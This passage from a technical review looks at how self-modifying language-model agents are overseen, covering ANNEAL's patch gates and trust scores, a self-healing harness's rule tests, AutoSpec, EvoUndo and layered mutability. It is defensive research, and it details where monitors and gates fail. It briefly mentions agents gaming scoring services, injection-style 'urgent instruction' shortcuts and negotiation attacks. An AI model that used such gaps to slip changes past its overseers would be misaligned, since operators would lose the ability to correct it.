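Plausibility measures the likelihood the language model assigns to the patch compared with a minimal edit. Consistency is 1 if the patched operator is well formed and contradicts neither the current facts nor the domain's fixed conditions, and 0 otherwise. Utility is the share of up to 20 similar past failures that the patch would have prevented, with half credit for partial help. Risk combines the estimated chance of breaking a rule about acceptable conduct with the share of operators affected. ANNEAL also subtracts a small penalty if the evaluation exceeds its time limit.

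The hotel patch's ratings of 0.97, 1, 0.8 and 0.122 give a score of 0.388 + 0.250 + 0.200 − 0.012 = 0.826. Hakim and colleagues report 0.838, which omits the 0.012 subtracted for risk. For a second version of the example, they report 0.87, but the formula gives 0.788. Neither error changes the decision, but an auditor who recalculated the scores would get different totals from those on record.

A patch needs only 0.18 to avoid rejection, one-fifth of the highest possible score. The last three patches in this table are invented:

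| Patch | Plausibility | Consistency | Utility | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel patch | 0.97 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.122 | 0.83 |
| Consistent, but implausible and useless | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Inconsistent and useless | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Plausible and consistent, but useless | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

All four patches pass the 0.18 threshold, below which ANNEAL discards a patch. A second rule makes this low threshold safer by sending any remaining patch that scores below 0.5, or has a risk above 0.6, to a person for review. The last patch in the table would proceed without review, although it would not have prevented any past failure. Hakim and colleagues recommend raising the 0.5 threshold to 0.7 where safety is critical, which would send that patch to a person.

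Utility is the only rating based on the outcomes of earlier tasks, and few of those exist early in a run. Every run began with an empty store of failures, and in the tests that produced its best results, ANNEAL patched the faulty operator after the first failure. When there are fewer than three similar cases, ANNEAL either relaxes the threshold or prompts a person for input.

Several repairs may also fit the same failure. The hotel service's refusal included a reason, but a refusal without one could mean that the card had reached its limit or that the hotel did not accept it. Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, tested whether it helps to keep such alternatives open, using 24 simulated devices with hidden operating conditions. Their controller assigned half the weight to a language model's repair and spread the other half over all the repairs that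 fitted the observations. Execution cost was 2.14% lower than when the controller relied on the model's repair alone. The reduction is small, and the devices were simple enough for the controller to list every alternative, which would rarely be possible for a booking service.

### Two vetoes that no score can outweigh

Risk can lower a patch's score by at most 0.10, so without the vetoes, a dangerous patch with good ratings elsewhere would still pass.

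The value veto checks each patch against rules that make an action obligatory, prohibited or permitted under some condition. It blocks a patch that would enable a prohibited action or weaken an obligatory condition. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for hotels above €300 a night. A schema update that made the approval field optional would weaken that condition, so ANNEAL would block it even if it scored 0.85.

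The causal veto depends on the estimated reach of a change. It applies if the patch's effects are too hard to identify (a rating below 0.5) or would spread too widely through the other procedures (a rating above 0.6). The hotel patch was rated 0.9 for identifiability and 0.20 for spread. ANNEAL can refer a patch to a person if it fails this check, instead of discarding it.

ANNEAL's vetoes limit changes to rules, whereas Georgas and Taylor's structural constraints limited changes to a program. Patches can alter only operators, so ANNEAL can't rewrite the rules used to judge its patches. Lenat gave Eurisko similar protection only after the heuristic H59 had exploited the lack of it.

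Like the policy checkers in SEVerA, the value veto can catch only the violations its rules cover. Hakim and colleagues use a language model to help extract those rules, and the model could miss a requirement such as the manager's approval.

### Trial runs and trust scores

The sandbox trial tests a patch on up to eight cases, drawn mainly from stored failures. With eight cases, the patch must score at least 80%, counting each partial success as half. With fewer than eight, a single failure is enough to reject it.

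A patch that breaks one case in five would pass five trials without a failure about 33% of the time (0.8^5). With eight trials and one failure allowed, it would pass about 50% of the time, so the larger trial is easier for this patch to pass. Requiring eight clean runs would reduce the pass rate to 17%.

Stored failures are good for testing whether a patch works, but less useful for detecting damage to tasks that used to succeed. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) run the old and new versions of an agent's instructions on the same cases and count those where only one version succeeds. If the versions were equally good, eight wins for the new version and no losses would happen by luck once in 256 times, and five or more wins out of eight about 36% of the time. They also tested a gate that accepted any rise in the average score, and the edits it accepted broke up to 42.8% of the tasks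 the agent had already solved.

Hakim and colleagues checked for such damage separately from the trial. In three tests of 30 tasks each, including valid uses of patched operators, every task succeeded both before and after the patches.

After a patch takes effect, ANNEAL keeps a trust score for it:

trust = (successes + 2) / (successes + failures + 3)

A new patch starts with a trust of 2/3, and the successful hotel booking raised that patch's trust to 3/4. ANNEAL rolls back a patch whose trust is below 0.3 over ten tasks. This limit is lenient, since a patch with two successes and eight failures has a trust of 4/13, or 0.31, and stays. Human approval counts as five successes, so an approved patch could fail ten times in a row and still have a trust of 7/18, or 0.39.

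Successes can also mislead. If the company lifted its block on corporate cards but the agent's information was out of date, the agent would keep charging personal cards. Each booking would succeed and increase trust in the patch.

Removing a bad rule may not undo its effects, either. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that added every lesson it wrote to its instructions. Its success rate on command-line tasks rose to 62%, then fell to 50% as the lessons accumulated. Removing eight harmful lessons raised it only to 52%, because the agent had written later lessons with the bad ones in view. Even removing all the lessons derived from them recovered only just over half of the loss. ANNEAL also shows its language model earlier patches as examples, so a bad patch could influence later ones. Its provenance records would at least help an engineer find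 those later patches.

### The 27 runs

The main comparison tests ANNEAL, ReAct and Reflexion in three settings, with three runs of 25 tasks in each setting, or nine runs per system. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions and keeps nothing between tasks. Reflexion also writes notes on its failures for later use.

| Setting | System | Tasks completed | Repeat failures left unresolved | Patches per run |
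|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | ANNEAL | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Travel | ReAct | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Travel | Reflexion | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Travel with random disruptions | ANNEAL | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Travel with random disruptions | ReAct | 97.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Travel with random disruptions | Reflexion | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| E-commerce | ANNEAL | 94.7% | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| E-commerce | ReAct | 78.7% | 13.3% | 0 |
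| E-commerce | Reflexion | 98.7% | 0% | 0 |

Reflexion did best in e-commerce, completing 74 of 75 tasks against ANNEAL's 71. Judged by the number of tasks completed alone, these runs give no reason to prefer ANNEAL to Reflexion. ANNEAL also completed every task in three IT support runs, with one patch per run, but those runs did not include the other systems.

The case for ANNEAL comes from separate stress tests, in which the researchers forced the same fault early in a run and again in six later tasks. They counted how often the fault reappeared in the later tasks, even if the agent then found a way round it:

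| Stress test | ANNEAL | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed flight-booking service | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Changed order-placement service | 0% | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Order placement, with reworded requests | 0% | 61.1% | 38.9% |

This is good evidence that a patch persists, and the reworded requests show that it applies to more than one phrasing. On order placement, the result was the same when Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed the patches. A system that kept written reflections on its failures between tasks still hit the flight fault every time.

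The practical benefit is harder to judge. In the flight test, every agent completed all the later tasks, so a repeated fault added steps but did not prevent a booking. ReAct and Reflexion cannot edit an operator, and Hakim and colleagues did not test an agent that simply saved the corrected call for next time. The three runs of each test also provide less evidence than three independent runs would, because the researchers injected the faults on a fixed schedule and the target failures followed the same pattern every time.

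### Removing one part at a time

Hakim and colleagues repeated the runs with parts of ANNEAL switched off. The "choice of planning mode" component decides when to plan quickly, plan more carefully or check preconditions.

| Version | Travel | Travel with disruptions | E-commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Without patches | 96.0% | 100% | 68.0% |
| Without the two vetoes | 100% | not reported | 94.7% |
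| Without precondition checks | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Without choice of planning mode | 100% | 95.3% | 94.7% |

Patching mattered most in e-commerce, where ANNEAL completed 20 fewer of the 75 tasks without it. Yet in a separate breakdown, the researchers attribute only 7.1% of ANNEAL's e-commerce successes, about five tasks, to earlier patches. They classify the other 92.9% as tasks that met no failure, but some of these may have run smoothly because of a patch.

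Removing the precondition checks raised the e-commerce result by three tasks, to Reflexion's level. The researchers explain that the checks detect some violations that ANNEAL cannot repair. An agent that ignored the warning could sometimes finish the task anyway.

### Were the gates ever tested?

Removing the vetoes changed nothing because they had blocked no patches in the main runs. ANNEAL accepted every patch it proposed, about 14 in its nine runs, and rolled none back. This would happen if the gates were good and all the patches were sound, but also if the gates accepted everything.

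Language models do make mistakes with such edits. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, asked models to repair 12 planning domains in which preconditions and effects had been added or removed at random. They scored the repairs with F1, which is 1 only if a model finds all the right edits and proposes no wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 0.38 and the best model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87. The best setting passed only 92% of the test plans on average. ANNEAL's task was easier because its model received an error message about a particular step. But its gate rejected nothing, which suggests that the faults were easy to repair.

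Hakim and colleagues give a proof about how quickly ANNEAL adapts. The proof assumes that each task gives an independent chance of proposing the right patch. If ANNEAL detects 80% of preventable failures and its gates wrongly pass at most 10% of bad patches, it should find a correct patch within five tasks 95% of the time. They support the 10% figure by pointing out that no patch was rolled back, but this is weak evidence because the rollback rule tolerates eight failures in ten.

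Two smaller tests did exercise the gates. In one, a shop's order service replaced its old authentication token with a signed one. ANNEAL proposed the correct update on each of six consecutive tasks, but the causal check referred every proposal to a person. Nobody was there to answer, so all six tasks failed. With the gates off, ANNEAL committed the update on the first task and completed all six.

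This shows that ANNEAL can recognise a sensitive edit, but not that it can recognise a bad one, because the update was correct and all six escalations concerned the same change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which a strict gate keeps a system stable but may discard useful changes. Here the gate disrupted six orders. Asking a person is still reasonable for a change that affects authentication, provided someone answers quickly.

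The other test used eight artificial patches, four safe and four unsafe, and ANNEAL's decisions all matched an expert's. This is the only direct evidence that the gates stop bad edits, and it is weak because a gate that missed a quarter of unsafe patches would still catch all four about 32% of the time.

Harder tests would include bad edits that appear to work. In one example from *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), an agent proposed a shortcut for cases where a tool's output contained an urgent instruction or what looked like a verification token. A gate that tested the shortcut only on the cases it was written for would have accepted it. The paper's gate also searched for cases where the shortcut would fail, and rejected it.

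### Repairs outside the three permitted kinds

ANNEAL cannot reorder a procedure, create a new operator or change a constraint that applies to several operators. It is best suited to faults in how a service is called, and the two accepted patches that Hakim and colleagues document from the travel and IT runs are schema updates. In e-commerce, neither the 14 failures involving constraints on orders nor the two in higher-level planning led to a successful patch.

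A permitted edit can sometimes achieve the same result as a forbidden one. Suppose a shop charges customers before reserving stock, and some orders fail because the last item has gone. ANNEAL can't swap the two steps, but it could add a precondition to the charging step that the stock is reserved. If another operator has reserved stock as an effect, the planner will now put that operator first. Otherwise, the precondition can never hold, and the shop can't charge anyone. The edited charging step would be consistent and easy to read, so the trial runs would have to catch the mistake.

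ANNEAL also ties each patch to one operator and its exact format. If a hotel service and a car-hire service both rename the same field, ANNEAL needs a separate patch for each.

*PACE* (2026) instead allows free-form edits to an agent's Python code, which could swap the shop's two steps directly. It forbids changes to the functions that call the language model, and tests each edit to the agent's problem-solving code against the current version on 12 fixed cases. An edit that broke one case in ten would break none of the 12 about 28% of the time. ANNEAL's narrow format at least lets an engineer see from the type of edit which part of an operator has changed.

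## Language-model agents that write their own rules and must pass a test to keep them

ANNEAL's gates accepted every patch in its main runs. A larger study, *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence of what a gate can catch. Its agents wrote rules for themselves in plain language, and a separate program decided which ones to keep. The program rejected 1,062 of the 2,306 proposed rules.

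A harness is the software around a language model, including its prompts, tools and control code. In this harness, the model never changes, but the agent can read and write rules in a shared workspace. The agent has no tool for editing the scoring service, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of accepted rules.

### From a failure to a rule

The harness works through four stages while the agent is running:

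1. Detect. After each turn, a scoring service rates task completion and coherence from 0 to 1. The harness reacts if ten readings pass without a gain of at least 0.02 and the best score is still below 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below its peak. It then checks the latest tool calls. If those also score badly, it saves the session as a test case.
2. Notice. The harness writes its finding in the workspace, where the agent can look it up.
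3. Heal. The agent reads the notice, inspects the turn that went wrong and writes a candidate rule.
4. Validate. The gate tests the rule and either keeps it for later tasks or retires it.

A low score early in a long task does not trigger a repair, because the agent may not have finished. The candidate rule applies during its trial, as H12' did in Eurisko, so a bad rule can affect real tasks before the gate removes it.

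### The admission test

Where possible, the gate replays up to three stored failures like the one that prompted the rule. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are sessions that scored well on at least one measure. A rule passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- The measure it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failures.
- No measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

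Tayebati and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps deleting or overwriting the wrong file. It proposes the rule "verify the target path before any destructive action", which raises the target score by 0.30. Suppose another agent proposes asking the user to confirm every such action, and one protected case is an overnight clean-up with no user present. Apart from the gain of 0.30, the numbers below are invented:

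| Replayed measure | Before | Verify the path | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion, wrong-file failure | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Task completion, overnight clean-up | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Correct tool calls, overnight clean-up | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Decision | | Keep | Retire |

The rule to ask the user fixes the original failure slightly better, but the gate retires it because the clean-up loses 0.35, and gains elsewhere cannot offset such a loss.

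When replay is impossible or inconclusive, the gate tests the rule over the next three sessions. It keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05. This trial includes no protected cases, so it can't detect damage to other tasks. If the harness has no earlier record, it sets the previous failure rate to 1, so a rule passes even if two of the three sessions still fail. A useless rule for a failure that occurs at random in half of all sessions would then pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

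### What the gate caught

The researchers ran 16 pairs of tests, each comparing an ordinary agent with the same agent inside the harness. The tasks involved everyday apps (AppWorld), a command line (Terminal-Bench), and airline and retail customer service. The agents ran on two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Haiku 4.5).

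The gate rejected 383 rules because of their replay results. Of these, 172 did not improve the failure that prompted them. The other 211 (55%) improved it but made something else worse, in one case lowering task completion by 0.60. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211.

Of the 631 rules that fixed their own failure, 420 passed replay and 211 did not, so about a third caused detectable damage. The true share could be higher, because a rule that harms one working task in ten would still pass a replay of two randomly chosen protected cases 81% of the time. It could also be lower, because agents behave differently from run to run and nobody measured how often a second replay would give the same result.

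The gate in *When Should Agents Remember?* searches for cases where a rule fails, and it can also send a rule back to be narrowed. It sent back a calendar rule that applied to any request containing "reschedule", because the rule also affected requests to cancel an event or change only a reminder. It accepted a narrowly worded rule for booking round-trip flights after 16 attempts to break the rule failed.

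By the harness study's counts, replay decided only 803 of the 2,306 proposals, and the weaker forward trial decided the other 65% or so. Replay on Terminal-Bench would have required rebuilding the whole task environment, and the gate accepted all 70 proposals there. On the airline tasks, the researchers limited replay length in agent turns, but the benchmark counted individual messages, so many replays stopped before reaching the relevant behaviour.

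### Whether the agents improved

Task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, by 0.004 to 0.146. Only two of the 95% intervals exclude zero, so the consistent direction is more persuasive than most of the individual results. Those two intervals are for AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra, where the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723, and retail service with Claude Sonnet 5, where it rose from 0.669 to 0.701.

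However, the harness also gives agents feedback and extra turns, and the researchers did not test a version that kept every rule immediately, so the scores don't show how much the gate contributed. The largest gain came on Terminal-Bench, where the gate rejected no rules, though each of those runs had only ten tasks.

A rule can pass its test without being useful. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes a preregistered study of 880 proposed code changes. One agent suggested edits to a set of learned rules, and another judged them. The judge accepted 55 of 89 edits, but results on unseen work did not improve.

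The harness raised the cost of running the tasks from $177 to $211, and repairs added another $93, bringing the total to 1.72 times the original cost. Tayebati and colleagues report that running time increased 1.7 to 7 times, but their figures for individual trials range from 2 to almost 9 times. Most of the delay came from waiting for scores after each turn.

### When accepted rules add up to a worse agent

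On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna led the ordinary agent by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks. By the last quarter it was 0.016 behind, and its active rules had grown from 13 to 70, all of which had passed the gate. The rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the model to use well.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), a study of the instruction files that coding agents use, reports that models follow instructions much less reliably as the instructions accumulate. An instruction's age or disuse is a poor guide to whether it should be deleted, so people need to know why it exists. The harness helps by recording the case, measure and gain behind each accepted rule.

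A second check replays the stored cases under all the active rules together. It missed Luna's decline because it detects only a drop of at least 0.05 in a single stored case. The decline was smaller and spread over many tasks, including some that the harness had never stored.

Equal margins for gains and losses can also let through a rule that does more harm than good. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a rule raises scores on those tasks by 0.05 but lowers scores on the rest by 0.049. Both changes are within the harness's limits, but the average score falls by about 0.03.

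*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a change is sure to help if its total gain on failed tasks exceeds the largest total loss allowed on the others. With a 20% failure rate and an allowed average loss of 0.05, the average gain on failed tasks must exceed 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.20. With a 5% failure rate, it must exceed 0.95, which is almost a complete repair. A good agent can therefore reach a point where no further change passes this test, unless the test uses each rule's measured losses instead of the largest allowed loss.

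The gate also depends on accurate scores. During development, the scoring model wrongly penalised agents for consulting the harness's own tools. This affected 14% of the explanations the researchers sampled, and clearer instructions reduced the figure to 0.17%.

Rules can also cause harm that the scores don't measure. A rule to include a customer's full record in every request might help an agent finish its tasks and expose private data without lowering any of the scores. Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent does not try to manipulate the scoring service or store behaviour somewhere the gate can't check.

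### AutoSpec: revising safety rules from false alarms and misses

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises the safety rules that block an agent's actions, whereas the harness controls the advice that an agent gives itself. It starts with expert-written rules and recordings of agents at work that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

A false alarm suggests a rule is too broad, and a missed danger suggests the rules are too narrow. AutoSpec compares the two groups using inductive logic programming, a method that searches for the simplest combination of conditions that is true of one set of examples and false of another. It uses those conditions to add a requirement, exception or separate branch, or drops an existing requirement. It then keeps the revision that scores best across all the labelled recordings.

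In the paper's worked example, the original rule flags every network call:

1. The rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that use a package manager, a program for installing software. AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers.
2. The rule misses a script that steals login credentials, because the script reaches the network through a separate process. AutoSpec finds that this script reads credentials and contacts an outside host, and adds that combination as a new branch.

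The revised rule flags a network call that does not come from a package manager, or a script that reads credentials and contacts an outside host. An engineer reading it might notice that the package-manager exception could let through a malicious package that someone tricked the agent into installing. The examples AutoSpec learned from contained no evidence against the exception, since all nine of their package-manager scripts were safe.

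Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on agents that run Python code and on simulated household robots. In the clearest test, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the recordings and then classified the other 30%:

| Rules | Unsafe recordings caught | Flagged recordings that were unsafe | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, experts' rules | 97.4% | 54.4% | 0.698 |
| Code, AutoSpec | 91.7% | 100% | 0.957 |
| Robots, experts' rules | 32.7% | 100% | 0.493 |
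| Robots, AutoSpec | 88.9% | 80.0% | 0.842 |

The experts' figures come from a different set of recordings, so the comparison is rough. The improvement for robots is large enough to be convincing. For code, AutoSpec eliminated the false alarms but may have missed more unsafe scripts. F1 would not show this trade-off because it counts both kinds of error equally.

The paper also reports higher F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93. The 0.93 score covers all 52 unsafe robot recordings in the dataset, so it probably includes some that AutoSpec learned from.

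Ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.45 for a language model's explanations of its own safety judgements. They did not rate the experts' original rules, so the study doesn't show whether the revisions made the rules harder to read.

AutoSpec can only combine conditions that engineers have defined, 16 to 24 in each domain. If no combination separates a dangerous recording from the safe ones, the case stays unresolved, so engineers can see where they need a new condition. Unlike ONCOCIN's checker, AutoSpec can therefore detect gaps in its vocabulary, but only after someone has recognised and labelled the danger.

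### The Organizational Control Layer: adding constraints without relaxing old ones

AutoSpec may loosen a safety rule if the labels support doing so, so careless or dishonest labelling could weaken protection. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a set of hard constraints that learning cannot change, such as a seller's minimum price. Learned rules can block additional actions but cannot permit anything the hard constraints forbid.

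When a prohibited action gets through, a language model writes a candidate rule. The system runs three attacks and three ordinary negotiations, with and without the candidate. To pass, the candidate must stop at least one violation, let none reach the buyer, and block no additional safe replies. The system then checks for duplicates and for rules that the recorded failure doesn't support.

Only three of the 26 candidate rules passed, all concerning private payment details or payment outside the official platform. One of the rejected rules told the seller not to act on a buyer's unverified claims of authority, such as "CTO approved". In the tests, the seller committed three violations with this rule and three without it, although a person reading the rule would probably approve it.

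Shi and colleagues then tested the rules on new buyers, with two different models playing both buyer and seller:

| Learned rules in force | Attacks with a violation, Qwen-plus | Attacks with a violation, Claude | Ordinary negotiations wrongly blocked, Qwen-plus | Ordinary negotiations wrongly blocked, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 52.8% | 0% | 0% |
| All 26 candidates | 28.9% | 30.6% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
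| The three that passed | 31.1% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |

The three rules gave about as much protection as all 26 and blocked no ordinary negotiations. The researchers did not test three randomly chosen rules, so part of that advantage may come from having fewer rules. They also instructed the seller to be vulnerable, so the violation rates don't apply to ordinary agents. With Qwen-plus, the three rules reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 99.4% to 83.9%.

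The result was clearer for a simpler failure, in which an agent ordered stock that was already on its way. The system learned to block a second order for the same product from the same supplier. In tests on other products, this stopped all 12 duplicate orders and allowed all 12 normal ones.

### EvoUndo: testing whether a change can be reversed

An engineer can delete a learned rule, but agents also change settings, tools and files, and deleting the new version of these may not bring back the old one. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The system can undo this only if it saved the original value. If the setting did not exist before the change, the system must delete it.

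EvoUndo applies a change in many starting states, runs the undo instructions and compares the result with the starting state. A language model wrote changes for 600 tasks, and 478 of the changes improved the agent. Of those, 197 (41%) failed the undo test.

At first, the model repaired none of the 197 failures when it received feedback and could revise the undo instructions. The instructions could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing, but not files, event listeners or the order of processing steps. After the researchers added operations to restore these, the model repaired 180 of the failures, so most had come from missing undo operations.

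Saving the affected data beforehand worked better than having a model write undo instructions. In a further 300 tasks, the system had to undo one change while keeping a later one:

| Method | Later change elsewhere | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the affected data | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo's written instructions | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

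Restoring everything failed because it also erased the later change. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for cases where a system can't save and restore the affected data directly, but they did not show that it works better in those cases. None of these methods can recall a sent email or reverse an order at another company.

### Changes that run deeper than inspection

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that self-modification becomes dangerous when it reaches deeper into an agent than its overseers can see. The paper divides a persistent agent into five layers:

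| Layer | What people can inspect |
|---|---|
| Original training | Only its effects on behaviour |
| Later training in how to behave | Only its effects on behaviour |
| Written self-description | The full text and every edit |
| Memory | The contents, but not how strongly each item affects decisions |
| Later changes to the model's weights | Very little beyond behaviour |

A change in one layer can spread to others. If an agent's description of itself changes from careful to decisive, the agent may store different memories, and those memories remain even if someone restores the old description.

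Tallam tested this by changing an agent's description from careful to decisive, letting it accumulate memories and then restoring the careful description. Another model scored the agent's answers for decisiveness. The original agent scored 2.0, the changed agent 7.0 and the restored agent 5.4, so 3.4 points of the 5-point shift, or 68%, remained. The test used one model and five tasks.

A follow-up with two other models also found that answers stayed different after the description returned to normal. But the memories in that test were generic technical questions and answers, and adding almost any text can change a model's responses. Tallam accepts that the follow-up can't show that memory carried the decisive behaviour forward.

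The argument also applies to the Self-Healing Harness. Its rules are readable and the model's weights stay fixed, but someone reading Luna's 70 rules could not tell how much each one affected the agent.

If the weights have not changed, operators can still clear the memory and the learned rules and restore the original description. The model then receives exactly the same input as before, but the agent loses everything useful it has learned. If the agent has also altered its own weights, operators need a saved copy of the old ones, and Tallam recommends testing behaviour regularly to detect when to restore them.
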